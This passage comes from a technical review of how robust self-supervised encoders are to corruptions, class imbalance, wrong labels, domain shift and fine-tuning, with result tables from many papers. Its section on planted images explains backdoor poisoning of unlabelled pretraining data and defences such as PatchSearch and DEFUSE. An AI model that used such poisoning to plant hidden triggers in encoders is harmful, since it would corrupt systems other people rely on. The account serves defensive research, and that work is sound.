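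The comparison with supervised training used CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-50 architecture and augmentations for both methods. As fog or frost became more severe, SimCLR's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40%, while the supervised network's stayed relatively stable. This ranking reverses the one on the distorted downstream datasets, where the encoders had learned from clean images.

The theory also suggests a remedy of adding the same type of corruption to the augmentations. This raised VICReg's accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9% with fog at the highest severity, and SimCLR's from 49.0% to 67.1% with fog one level milder. Across 16 corruptions at five severities, it helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases, but it didn't help with spatter or changes in brightness. Van Assel and colleagues point out that their theory assumes the useful and noisy components are separate, whereas strong spatter can hide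 the object itself. The developer also has to know the type of corruption, though not its exact strength.

### Rare classes

A large collection of photographs may contain thousands of dogs and only a few pangolins. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, pretrained encoders on imbalanced versions of ImageNet and on balanced versions with the same number of images. In the largest imbalanced version in the table, the rarest class had five images. They fitted a linear probe on the whole balanced dataset, and separately fine-tuned the encoders on photographs of birds, cars, aircraft and pets.

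| Pretraining images and test | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, imbalanced | Supervised, balanced | Supervised, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000, ImageNet probe | 50.4% | 49.5% | 54.3% | 52.9% |
| 29,000, ImageNet probe | 37.0% | 36.6% | 40.5% | 37.3% |
| 116,000, four other datasets | 80.3% | 80.2% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| 29,000, four other datasets | 77.4% | 77.8% | 67.4% | 65.8% |

Imbalance hurt the supervised encoder more in every row, but most of the differences are small. The supervised encoder also kept its lead on ImageNet. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found the same pattern. On classes with fewer than 20 images, imbalance lowered supervised accuracy from 44.9% to 41.0% while MoCo v2 stayed at about 31%, so the supervised features were still much better for rare classes.

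Liu and colleagues think self-supervised encoders learn features from the common classes that also help with the rare ones. Suppose two common classes differ in one feature, and both vary widely in a second feature that doesn't distinguish them. A rare class differs from both in the second feature. A supervised network learns the first feature and overfits the few examples of the rare class, while a self-supervised network learns both features because both account for much of the variation. Liu and colleagues proved this for simple linear networks.

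They also built a version of CIFAR-10 to test the idea. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, with the labelled object in the left half and a random picture in the right. Five rare classes had ten images each, with a blank left half and the object on the right. A linear probe trained on plenty of rare-class images scored 70.1% with SimCLR's features and 44.3% with supervised ones. But the design strongly favours SimCLR, because the random right halves came from all of CIFAR-10, so about half of them probably showed unlabelled objects from the "rare" classes. A real collection would have few images of rare classes, even unlabelled ones.

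Contrastive methods have their own difficulty with class imbalance because they favour an even spread of features. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues proved in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) that several methods favour features that divide the data into groups of roughly equal size. If the classes in a batch aren't equally common, lighting or pose may divide it more evenly than the classes do, and training then favours representing those instead.

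They tested this by filling each ImageNet batch with images from very few classes, while using every image equally often overall. With eight classes per batch, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.2 points. With two, VICReg's and MSN's each fell by 17.7 points. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points for MAE, whose loss doesn't compare images in a batch.

These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues', because the two studies changed different things. Liu and colleagues made some classes rarer in the dataset, but their batches could still mix images from many classes. Assran and colleagues used batches with only two classes, which is a much more extreme test, and didn't include a supervised network for comparison.

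Their test on naturally uneven data showed a smaller effect. They pretrained MSN on iNaturalist, which has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species. Replacing its bias toward equal groups with the true class frequencies raised accuracy on species from 29.1% to 32.1%, and a rough guess at the shape of the distribution gave 30.1%. When they used the same guess on ImageNet, where the classes are nearly balanced, accuracy on species fell from 41.9% to 22.0%, so assuming the wrong distribution can lower accuracy far more than using the right one would raise it.

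Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Robustness of Distributed Self-Supervised Learning Frameworks Against Non-IID Data*, studied pretraining spread across several sites with different data. Their theory similarly predicts that masked-image methods tolerate these differences better than contrastive methods. Masked reconstruction therefore looks better than contrastive learning when classes are uneven, but worse when strong noise covers the images.

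### Wrong labels

Rotation pretraining reduced the harm from wrong labels in Hendrycks and colleagues' earlier experiments. *Pre-train to Gain* tests newer methods, using only the task's own images. A ResNet-18 was trained with SimCLR for 100 passes and then on the noisy labels for 10. The next table compares it with networks that started from random or ImageNet weights and had the same 10 passes with labels. All accuracies are for clean CIFAR-10 test images.

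| Wrong training labels | Random start | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on the task's images | Gain from SimCLR over random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% | 5.4 points |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 6.0 points |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 9.8 points |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% | 18.0 points |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% | 29.9 points |

Pretraining added 5.4 points even when every label was correct, so much of the gain at low noise has little to do with wrong labels. The extra gain at high noise is the evidence of robustness. Barlow Twins gave similar results, and on CIFAR-100 with 80% wrong labels it raised accuracy from 9.7% to 30.9%.

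Ten passes may be too few for a network that starts from random weights, so the researchers extended supervised training to 100 passes on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The network without pretraining took longer to reach its best accuracy and then rapidly overfitted to the wrong labels. The pretrained network reached higher accuracy and overfitted more slowly.

Human labeling errors are a more realistic test than random ones. On CIFAR-10 with about 40% of labels wrong through human error, SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%. This 6-point gain is smaller than the 9.8-point gain with random errors at the same rate, although pretraining was also half as long in the human-error experiment. Another possible reason is that people tend to confuse classes that look alike, and an encoder trained without labels may also place those classes close together.

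The comparison with DINOv2 used EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and small transformers. Some encoders pretrained on the EuroSAT images alone, while others started from downloaded DINOv2 weights:

| Starting point | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 90.0% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| MSN on EuroSAT | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| DINOv2's method on EuroSAT | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
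| MAE on EuroSAT | 95.7% | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| Downloaded DINOv2, fine-tuned | 96.8% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Downloaded DINOv2, linear probe | 94.4% | 93.6% | 92.6% |

With 40% wrong labels, five of the seven methods pretrained on EuroSAT beat the fine-tuned DINOv2 weights, compared with three of seven when the labels were correct. DINOv2 also learned without labels, so the difference comes from the pretraining images and method. Pretraining on the task's own images only has this advantage when there are enough of them. For outlining objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, with only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights worked much better than self-supervised pretraining on those images alone.

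### Planted images

An attacker can plant images in unlabelled web data to influence an encoder trained on it. The attacker adds the same small mark to a few images of one category, and the encoder learns to associate the mark with that category. A classifier built on the encoder then works normally on unmarked images but tends to assign marked ones to the attacker's category. This hidden association is called a backdoor.

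Contrastive training is vulnerable because the attacker's mark helps the network match two views of an image, as the watermarks that misled SimCLR did. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues were the first to study such attacks on encoders trained on images alone, in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They argue that the attacks are especially practical against these encoders because the training datasets are too large to inspect.

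In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of planting about 650 images in a pretraining set of 127,000. They used a transformer pretrained with MoCo v3 and a linear probe trained on clean labels. The middle column gives the share of marked images from other categories that the classifier assigned to the attacker's category.

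| Pretraining | Marked images assigned to the attacker's category | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Planted images, no defence | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Planted images, mixing augmentation | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Planted images, filtering | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| Planted images, both defences | 0.4% | 75.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary images didn't change, so a normal test would miss the attack. Doubling the number of planted images raised the error rate on marked images from 34.5% to 51.2%. The attack also worked on a downstream task with different categories. After the researchers planted images of one kind of food in the pretraining data, a food classifier labeled about 63% of marked images of other foods as that food.

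The mixing augmentation pastes part of one training image into another, which discourages the network from relying on small regions. The filter, called PatchSearch, first trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups the images by their features. It then finds the region of an image that most affects which group the image falls into, copies that region onto other images and counts how many change group. PatchSearch uses the images whose regions have an unusually strong effect to train a classifier that searches the rest of the dataset. In the experiment in the table, PatchSearch found almost 99% of the planted images. About half of the images it removed were harmless, but accuracy fell only slightly. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports better results with a later filter.

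Fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean labelled data is a weaker defence, reducing the error rate on marked images from 34.5% to about 14%. An undefended MAE encoder looked much less vulnerable, at about 2% after fine-tuning with few labels, but it was less accurate than a defended MoCo v3 encoder. Attackers can plant images in labelled datasets too, and Tejankar and colleagues didn't compare training with and without labels. Their results therefore show that attacks on unlabelled data work, but not that the same number of planted images does more harm without labels.

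PatchSearch assumes a visible mark smaller than the object. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) write that newer attacks can use changes people can't see, and that planting as little as 0.001% of the training data can be enough, a figure they cite from work on encoders trained on images and captions. Their defence checks inputs when the encoder is in use, so it doesn't need the training data. An image generator tries to recreate each input from its features, and a second encoder compares the result with the original. If a marked photograph of a dog has features like those of a banana, the generator will tend to produce a banana, and the mismatch exposes the attack. Chen and colleagues found that this detected attacks better than earlier methods, for encoders trained with or without captions. The developer has to generate an extra image for every input checked.

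## Does pretraining on unlabelled target data help?

A laboratory with labelled tissue slides from three hospitals can often get slides from a fourth long before a pathologist has time to label them. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation. The developer has labels from a source domain, here the first three hospitals, but only unlabelled inputs from the target domain, where the model has to work. Pretraining on those unlabelled inputs has helped a great deal with tissue slides and speech, but on several other realistic datasets it gave no improvement over ordinary supervised training.

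### Making the two domains look alike

The older remedy tries to make source and target features indistinguishable. If a classifier works on the source features, and the target features have the same distribution, it should work on the target too. Domain-adversarial training does this with an extra network *d* that guesses which domain each input came from. With *f* for the encoder, *c* for the classifier and *k* for the true domain of *x*, it solves

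$$\min_{f,c}\ \max_{d}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[L(c(f(x)),y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}\left[L(d(f(x)),k)\right]$$

The domain guesser tries to lower its own loss, while the encoder tries to raise it and also keep the source classes apart.

Matching distributions doesn't guarantee that the right classes match. The encoder could map butterfly photographs onto clock sketches and clock photographs onto butterfly sketches. The domains would then be indistinguishable, but every photograph would get the wrong label. The opposing goals can also make training unstable.

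Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, kept the aim of alignment but dropped the domain guesser. They trained one encoder to classify labelled source images and, at the same time, to solve pretext tasks on images from both domains:

$$\min\ L_{\text{class}}(\text{source})+\sum_{j}L_{j}(\text{source and target})$$

The tasks were to predict how an image had been rotated, whether it was upside down, and which part of it a patch came from. Each task has only a linear layer of its own, so the encoder must produce features that work for both domains. Pixel-prediction tasks, such as colourisation, helped little and sometimes did harm. Sun and colleagues explain that these tasks need details such as brightness, which are often what differs between the domains.

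| Labelled source and unlabelled target | Source labels only | With pretext tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | 44.9% | 98.9% |
| US postal digits (USPS) to MNIST digits | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 photographs | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 photographs | 56.1% | 74.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) to MNIST digits | 92.2% | 85.8% |

The method matched or beat the best earlier result on three of seven benchmarks, but it worsened transfer from house numbers. Photographs of house numbers usually show parts of the neighbouring digits, and the network could predict the rotation from those without using the digit in the middle.

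Sun and colleagues also tried pretraining on the pretext tasks and then fine-tuning on source labels, but reported almost no benefit. Three years later, Shen and colleagues got strong results from the same two steps, using contrastive learning and related methods to pretrain on both domains.

### How a classifier can transfer while the domains stay apart

Shen and colleagues' procedure has no step that brings the domains together, and the domains stayed separate. To explain why the classifier transferred anyway, they treat images as points in a graph, where the weight of the link between two images is the chance that augmentation produces both as views of the same original. For example, a tight crop can make a clock look like a butterfly, and removing colour can make a photograph look like a sketch.

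Take four images: a sketch and a photograph of a clock, and a sketch and a photograph of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. Suppose that one view in a positive pair looks like a clock sketch, and that the other view has these invented chances:

- 60% that it also looks like a clock sketch (*ρ*, same class and domain)
- 20% that it looks like a butterfly sketch (*β*, only the class differs)
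- 15% that it looks like a clock photograph (*α*, only the domain differs)
- 5% that it looks like a butterfly photograph (*γ*, both differ)

The other three images have the same chances, with the names changed. A feature can vary over the four images in four basic patterns. A pattern's strength (its eigenvalue) is the sum of one image's chances for the images where the pattern has the same sign as on that image, minus its chances for the images where the sign differs. For the pattern that separates clocks from butterflies, the strength is 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.50.

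| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | Strength if *α* and *γ* are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Shen and colleagues analyse a contrastive loss whose best encoder can be calculated exactly. An encoder that has three numbers per image keeps the three strongest patterns, each scaled by the square root of its strength. The constant pattern is useless, which leaves two coordinates, domain and class:

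- Clock sketch: (0.77, 0.71)
- Butterfly sketch: (0.77, −0.71)
- Clock photograph: (−0.77, 0.71)
- Butterfly photograph: (−0.77, −0.71)

The clock and butterfly sketches differ only in the second coordinate, so a linear classifier trained on them separates the two classes by the sign of that coordinate. It also classifies both photographs correctly without training on any photograph labels, even though the two domains are slightly further apart (1.55) than the two classes (1.41).

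Now suppose augmentation is more likely to turn a clock sketch into a butterfly photograph (15%) than into a clock photograph (5%). The mixed pattern becomes stronger than the class pattern and replaces it. The sketches keep their coordinates, but the clock photograph moves to (−0.77, −0.71) and the butterfly photograph to (−0.77, 0.71). The same classifier now gets both photographs wrong.

Shen and colleagues proved a version of this for many classes and many images. The classifier transfers if augmentation is less likely to change both class and domain than to change either one alone (*γ* < *α* and *γ* < *β*), and most likely to change neither. Their proof assumes a very regular random graph. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed that assumption and the condition on *β*. In its analysis, photographs of dogs need to be sufficiently more connected to cartoon dogs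 than to cartoon cats, but they don't need to be more connected to cartoon dogs than to photographs of cats.

### Testing the explanation

Shen and colleagues compared their procedure with domain-adversarial training and with SENTRY, a method that trains on the labels it predicts for target images. They ran each competing method with its usual augmentations and again with the stronger contrastive ones, and the table shows the better result. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches and other styles, while Living-17 and Entity-30 come from ImageNet. Pretraining used SwAV in every row except the last, which used SimCLR.

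| Accuracy on the target | Source labels only | Domain-adversarial | SENTRY | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs of styles | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% |

Pretraining beat or nearly matched the best competing method on every dataset. Adding unlabelled images from other related domains raised its accuracy to 51.7% on DomainNet and 82.0% on Living-17. None of the methods in the table started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much pretraining on target data adds to a general encoder.

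The features largely matched the theory's predictions. On DomainNet, a classifier given the SwAV features confused two domains 7.5% of the time and two classes 7.0% of the time, so the domains were about as easy to tell apart as the classes. With domain-adversarial features, it confused the domains 13.6% of the time. The directions in feature space that separated domains were also nearly perpendicular to those that separated classes.

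To estimate the links, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell augmented images of one group, such as clock sketches, from those of another, with more errors meaning a stronger link. The conditions held on both datasets they measured, although on DomainNet the error rate was only slightly higher for groups that differed only in domain (27.4%) than for groups that differed in both domain and class (25.1%). A formula based on the ratios *α*/*γ* and *β*/*γ* accounted for 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy gains across the 12 DomainNet pairs. This is modest support, because the formula has two parameters fitted to only 12 data points.

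The stronger evidence comes from removing the images that connect the domains. Shen and colleagues did this by pretraining on only the Living-17 images that a domain classifier could most easily assign to a domain. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

### Speech and text

Speech recognition gives the clearest evidence that the match between pretraining data and target matters, separately from the amount of data. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) hid stretches of each recording and trained a model to tell the correct code for each hidden moment from 100 wrong ones. They kept the pretraining data at 450 hours and varied the split between audiobooks, the target, and TED talks. They then fine-tuned the model on ten hours of transcribed speech. The table gives the word error rate on audiobooks as a percentage,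 so lower is better.

| Pretraining audio | Transcripts of talks | Transcripts of phone calls | Transcripts of audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All talks | 23.1 | 28.7 | 16.1 |
| A quarter audiobooks | 16.0 | 20.8 | 12.6 |
| Half audiobooks | 14.5 | 18.3 | 11.5 |
| Three-quarters audiobooks | 14.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| All audiobooks | 15.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 |

Replacing a quarter of the talks in the pretraining data with audiobooks cut errors by almost a third when the fine-tuning transcripts came from talks. Replacing all the talks was worse than keeping some. Hsu and colleagues think that fine-tuning works better if the encoder was also pretrained on speech like the labelled speech. These results favour pretraining on both domains, as Shen and colleagues did.

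Pretraining on a small amount of unlabelled target audio helps only a little. When an encoder had been pretrained on talks and was fine-tuned on transcripts of talks, adding ten hours of audiobooks to the pretraining lowered the error rate only from 23.1% to 21.8%. Adding a hundred hours lowered it to 18.8%, and 960 hours to 13.9%. Continuing to pretrain an existing encoder worked about as well as pretraining on all the data together, so developers don't have to start again for each new domain.

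Hsu and colleagues report that pretraining on unlabelled target audio closes 66% to 73% of the gap between models trained on transcripts from another domain and models trained on transcripts from the target. The baseline had no pretraining, so part of the gain comes from pretraining in general. Their smaller models allow a fairer estimate. A model pretrained on talks and audiobooks, then trained on audiobook transcripts, had an error rate of 28.9% on phone calls. Adding unlabelled phone calls to the pretraining lowered it to 16.9%, and replacing the audiobook transcripts with phone call transcripts lowered it to 10.8%. The unlabelled calls still closed about two-thirds of the gap, though they also increased the total amount of audio.

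The evidence from text is less direct because Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned on labels from the target domain itself. They continued to pretrain RoBERTa on text from the target field and, as a control, on text from an unrelated field:

| Task (F1 score) | RoBERTa | Target field added | Unrelated field added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of citations in computer science papers | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
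| Chemical and protein relations in biomedical papers | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| Topics of news articles | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

The largest gain is the least certain, since the citation test has only 139 examples. But training on unrelated text usually lowered scores, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The gains tended to be larger in the two scientific fields, whose vocabulary overlapped least with RoBERTa's original training text.

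### Where unlabelled data didn't help

Most tests of domain adaptation use shifts such as from photographs to sketches. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) used shifts that arise in practice and added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets. They ran more than 600 experiments, using the same augmentations for every method on the image classification tasks. For pretraining, they used SwAV on images and masked-word prediction on text. The datasets use different metrics, and higher is better on all of them.

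| Dataset | What changes | Unlabelled data from the target? | Supervised | Domain-adversarial | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours | Hospital | Yes | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 |
| FMoW, land use | Year and region | Yes | 34.8 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap, wealth | Country | Yes | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| iWildCam, animal species | Camera | No, other cameras | 32.2 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
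| Amazon, review ratings | Reviewer | Yes | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Group mentioned | No, other comments | 66.6 | – | 65.7 |

Pretraining clearly helped only on Camelyon17, though it helped a little on FMoW. Domain-adversarial training never beat supervised training. Labels for the same images would have helped far more. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on the true labels of FMoW's "unlabelled" images, the score rose to 58.7.

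Some of these results are weaker evidence against target pretraining than others. On iWildCam and CivilComments, the unlabelled data came from outside the target. Many of the supervised models also started from ImageNet or BERT weights, so the comparison often measures what the extra data add to a general encoder. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training text resembled the reviews and comments.

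The connectivity argument gives another reason. Contrastive augmentations change colours, and much of the difference between hospitals' slides comes from staining, so the augmentations connect slides from different hospitals. Camera-trap images are harder to connect across locations, because cropping or changing colours doesn't make a savannah look like a rainforest. Each camera is also fixed in place, so its images share much the same background, which makes them easy to link with one another and hard to link with images from other cameras. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentations for text and molecules because good ones aren't well developed.

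Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, measured the links on two of the datasets:

| Dataset | *α*, only domain differs | *β*, only class differs | *γ*, both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

They conclude that iWildCam violates Shen and colleagues' condition, because *γ* is larger than *β*, and that this explains why pretraining helped so little there. The numbers don't support this well. The difference between *β* and *γ* is small, and HaoChen and colleagues showed that the condition on *β* isn't needed. In the four-image example, a classifier trained on sketches still classifies the photographs correctly when only that condition fails. The ratio that mattered most in Shen and colleagues' formula, *α*/*γ*, is 1.5 for iWildCam and 1.05 for Camelyon17, so by that measure iWildCam should transfer better. Averages over a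 few groups may be too crude to predict which datasets will benefit from pretraining.

Qu and Xie's remedy doesn't depend on this diagnosis. They leave pretraining unchanged and add the missing links during fine-tuning, with augmentations designed for the particular shift. For iWildCam, they cut out each animal and paste it onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. For Camelyon17, they vary the colours of the two tissue stains. A third task is to classify stars and other objects from their changing brightness. Only bright, nearby objects have labels, so they simulate how each object would look from further away.

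| Method, score on the target | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | Astronomical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 |
| Supervised, targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 |
| Pretraining, then targeted augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |

Combining pretraining with augmentation did best every time, but on iWildCam the augmentation alone accounted for 5.7 of the 6.5 points gained. The encoder there had been pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, so we also can't tell from this test whether pretraining on images from the target cameras would have worked with better links. The strongest evidence for combining the two comes from astronomy, where each alone added about 6 points and both together added almost 19. On Camelyon17, the supervised baseline used no augmentation, which exaggerates the benefit of pretraining;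 Sagawa and colleagues' baseline with augmentation scored 82.0.

To use targeted augmentation, someone has to know how the domains differ and write a program that imitates the difference. This is feasible for stain colours or distance, but much harder for a shift that nobody has identified.

### Adapting to one test input at a time

All these methods need a collection of target inputs before deployment. Sun and colleagues suggested that their joint training might also work with very small target samples, and test-time training reduces the sample to a single input.

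The developer first trains an encoder on source data with two outputs, one for the class and one for a pretext task such as rotation. When a test image *x* arrives, its class is unknown, but the program can rotate it and knows the correct angles. It therefore takes one or more gradient steps on the rotation loss for that image alone, and then classifies the image with the adjusted encoder:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{rot}}(x;\theta)$$

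Here *η* is the step size. For a small step, the unknown classification loss changes by approximately

$$L(\theta',x,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\approx-\eta\ \nabla L(\theta,x,y)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{rot}}(x;\theta)$$

A training step on the rotation task helps classification if the gradients of the two tasks point in broadly the same direction, so that changes which make the rotation easier to recognise do the same for the class, and it does harm if the gradients conflict. With house numbers, for instance, the step might only improve the network's use of neighbouring digits to recognise the rotation.

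In test-time training, the program can restore the original weights after each image or keep the changes for the next one. Keeping them suits a camera whose lens slowly gets dirty, because each image adds information about the same shift. However, mistakes can also build up. Test-time training doesn't require the developer to know the target domain in advance, but every prediction needs extra training steps, which may be too slow for a large encoder or a device that must respond immediately.

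### When a general encoder is enough

Pretraining a large general encoder on target data can be unnecessary if its original data cover the target's conditions. For example, RoBERTa's training text included news articles, and pretraining it on more of them didn't improve its classification of news topics.

On iWildCam, Qu and Xie fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the labelled source images and reached 42.8 on the new cameras, without pretraining on any unlabelled camera-trap images. This is well above the 36.9 of their best ResNet-50 and close to the 44.0 that Sagawa and colleagues reached by training on true labels for the extra cameras. CLIP's network was much larger than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its pretraining data. But the same network scored only 7.8 when trained from scratch. Targeted augmentation added just 1.4 points to CLIP's score.

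The case for pretraining on target data remains strong in fields that general collections cover poorly, such as telephone speech and scientific text, and it probably holds for specialised images too. *Pre-train to Gain* found that when many labels were wrong, pretraining on the task's own satellite images could work better than using even DINOv2's weights. It also cites similar gains over DINOv2 on specialised tasks for LeJEPA, a 2025 self-supervised method. However, the labelled and test images in the satellite experiment came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how much target images help when all the labels come from elsewhere.

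Without target labels, a developer cannot directly check whether the extra pretraining worked. Sun and colleagues chose their settings by combining the error on source images with the distance between the average source and target features. That rule would be a poor guide for contrastive pretraining, which can transfer well even when the features of the two domains stay far apart. Sagawa and colleagues instead used labelled examples from a third domain. With even a small labelled sample from the target, a developer could test more directly whether a general encoder is already good enough.

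## Does robustness survive adaptation to the downstream task?

Fine-tuning usually makes an encoder more accurate on ordinary test data but can make it less accurate under distribution shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on ten shifts, starting from the same pretrained encoders. On average, fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate on ordinary data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

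### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning normally starts with a good encoder and a randomly initialized classifier, called the head. Early errors come mostly from the head, but gradient descent also changes the encoder to correct them.

Kumar and colleagues analysed this in a linear network that predicts *v*ᵀ*Bx*, where the matrix *B* is the encoder and the vector *v* is the head. For a training input *x* with target *y*, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

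$$\nabla_B\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)^2=2\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

Training has no effect in directions orthogonal to every training input, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data but not the features in other directions. It also changes the head, which is applied to both sets of features.

Suppose the correct output is 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂), the pretrained encoder computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, and *x*₂ is always zero in the training data. A linear probe learns a head weight of 2 and is correct on all inputs. Fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 increases both the head weight and the encoder's weight on *x*₁ until their product is 2, with the head weight at about 1.25 and the encoder's weight at about 1.60. The encoder's weight on *x*₂ stays at 1, so the finished model computes about 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It fits the training data perfectly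 but underestimates the effect of *x*₂.

Kumar and colleagues proved that larger linear networks have the same problem when the features are good and the shifted inputs include directions missing from the training data. The error is present throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. Their lower bound on the error grows with the initial misalignment of the head,

$$\varphi^2=\left|(v_0^{\top}v_{*})^2-(v_{*}^{\top}v_{*})^2\right|$$

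where *v*₀ is the starting head and *v*\* the correct one. This suggests fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning everything from there. In the example, the head would start at 2, the error would be zero and nothing would change. The proof that this works covers only perfect features, but it also worked well with real networks:

| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
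|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted data, average of ten tests | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Sketches to other styles (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| North America to Africa and Europe (FMoW) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were made in nearly the same way as the original datasets. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%. Fine-tuning also changed the features of ordinary images more than those of shifted ones, as the theory predicts. Fitting the probe before fine-tuning made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller.

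The probe's advantage depends on good features. With MoCo v1, whose features are weaker than MoCo v2's, fine-tuning could do better than the probe under shift. The encoders also included CLIP, which learned from captions, so distortion isn't specific to self-supervised pretraining.

### When to stop, and whether to train jointly

The length of training also affects how robust an adapted model looks. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) pretrained a small transformer with MAE on 100 ImageNet classes and then fine-tuned it. Other networks started from random weights and learned from labels while also learning to copy the pretrained network's attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other patch.

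Ponnock divided accuracy on shifted images by accuracy on ordinary ones. The paper calls this ratio effective robustness, but it is one minus the relative drop, not the quantity that Taori and colleagues defined. The ranges cover three runs of each method:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Share of accuracy kept under shift |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 84.6–85.0% | 41.7–42.0% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 89.0–89.3% | 49.1–49.6% |
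| Copied attention, stopped early | 82.5–88.0% | 43.7–47.8% |
| Copied attention, full schedule | 87.9–88.5% | 48.5–49.0% |

The fine-tuned networks kept a clear advantage over those trained from scratch. Copying attention looked less robust than fine-tuning when training stopped as soon as ordinary accuracy levelled off, but most of the gap disappeared when training ran to the end. In one of these runs, the share of accuracy kept under shift rose by 3.5 points over 55 passes through the training data, while ordinary accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

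Longer training doesn't always help, though. Of two fine-tuned networks with almost equal ordinary accuracy, the one partway through its training schedule was 2 points more accurate under shift than the one that had finished. This is only one pair, but Ponnock also cites earlier work in which effective robustness, in Taori and colleagues' sense, fell during fine-tuning. By that measure, longer training also made the attention-copying networks less robust, because their accuracy under shift rose by less than their higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

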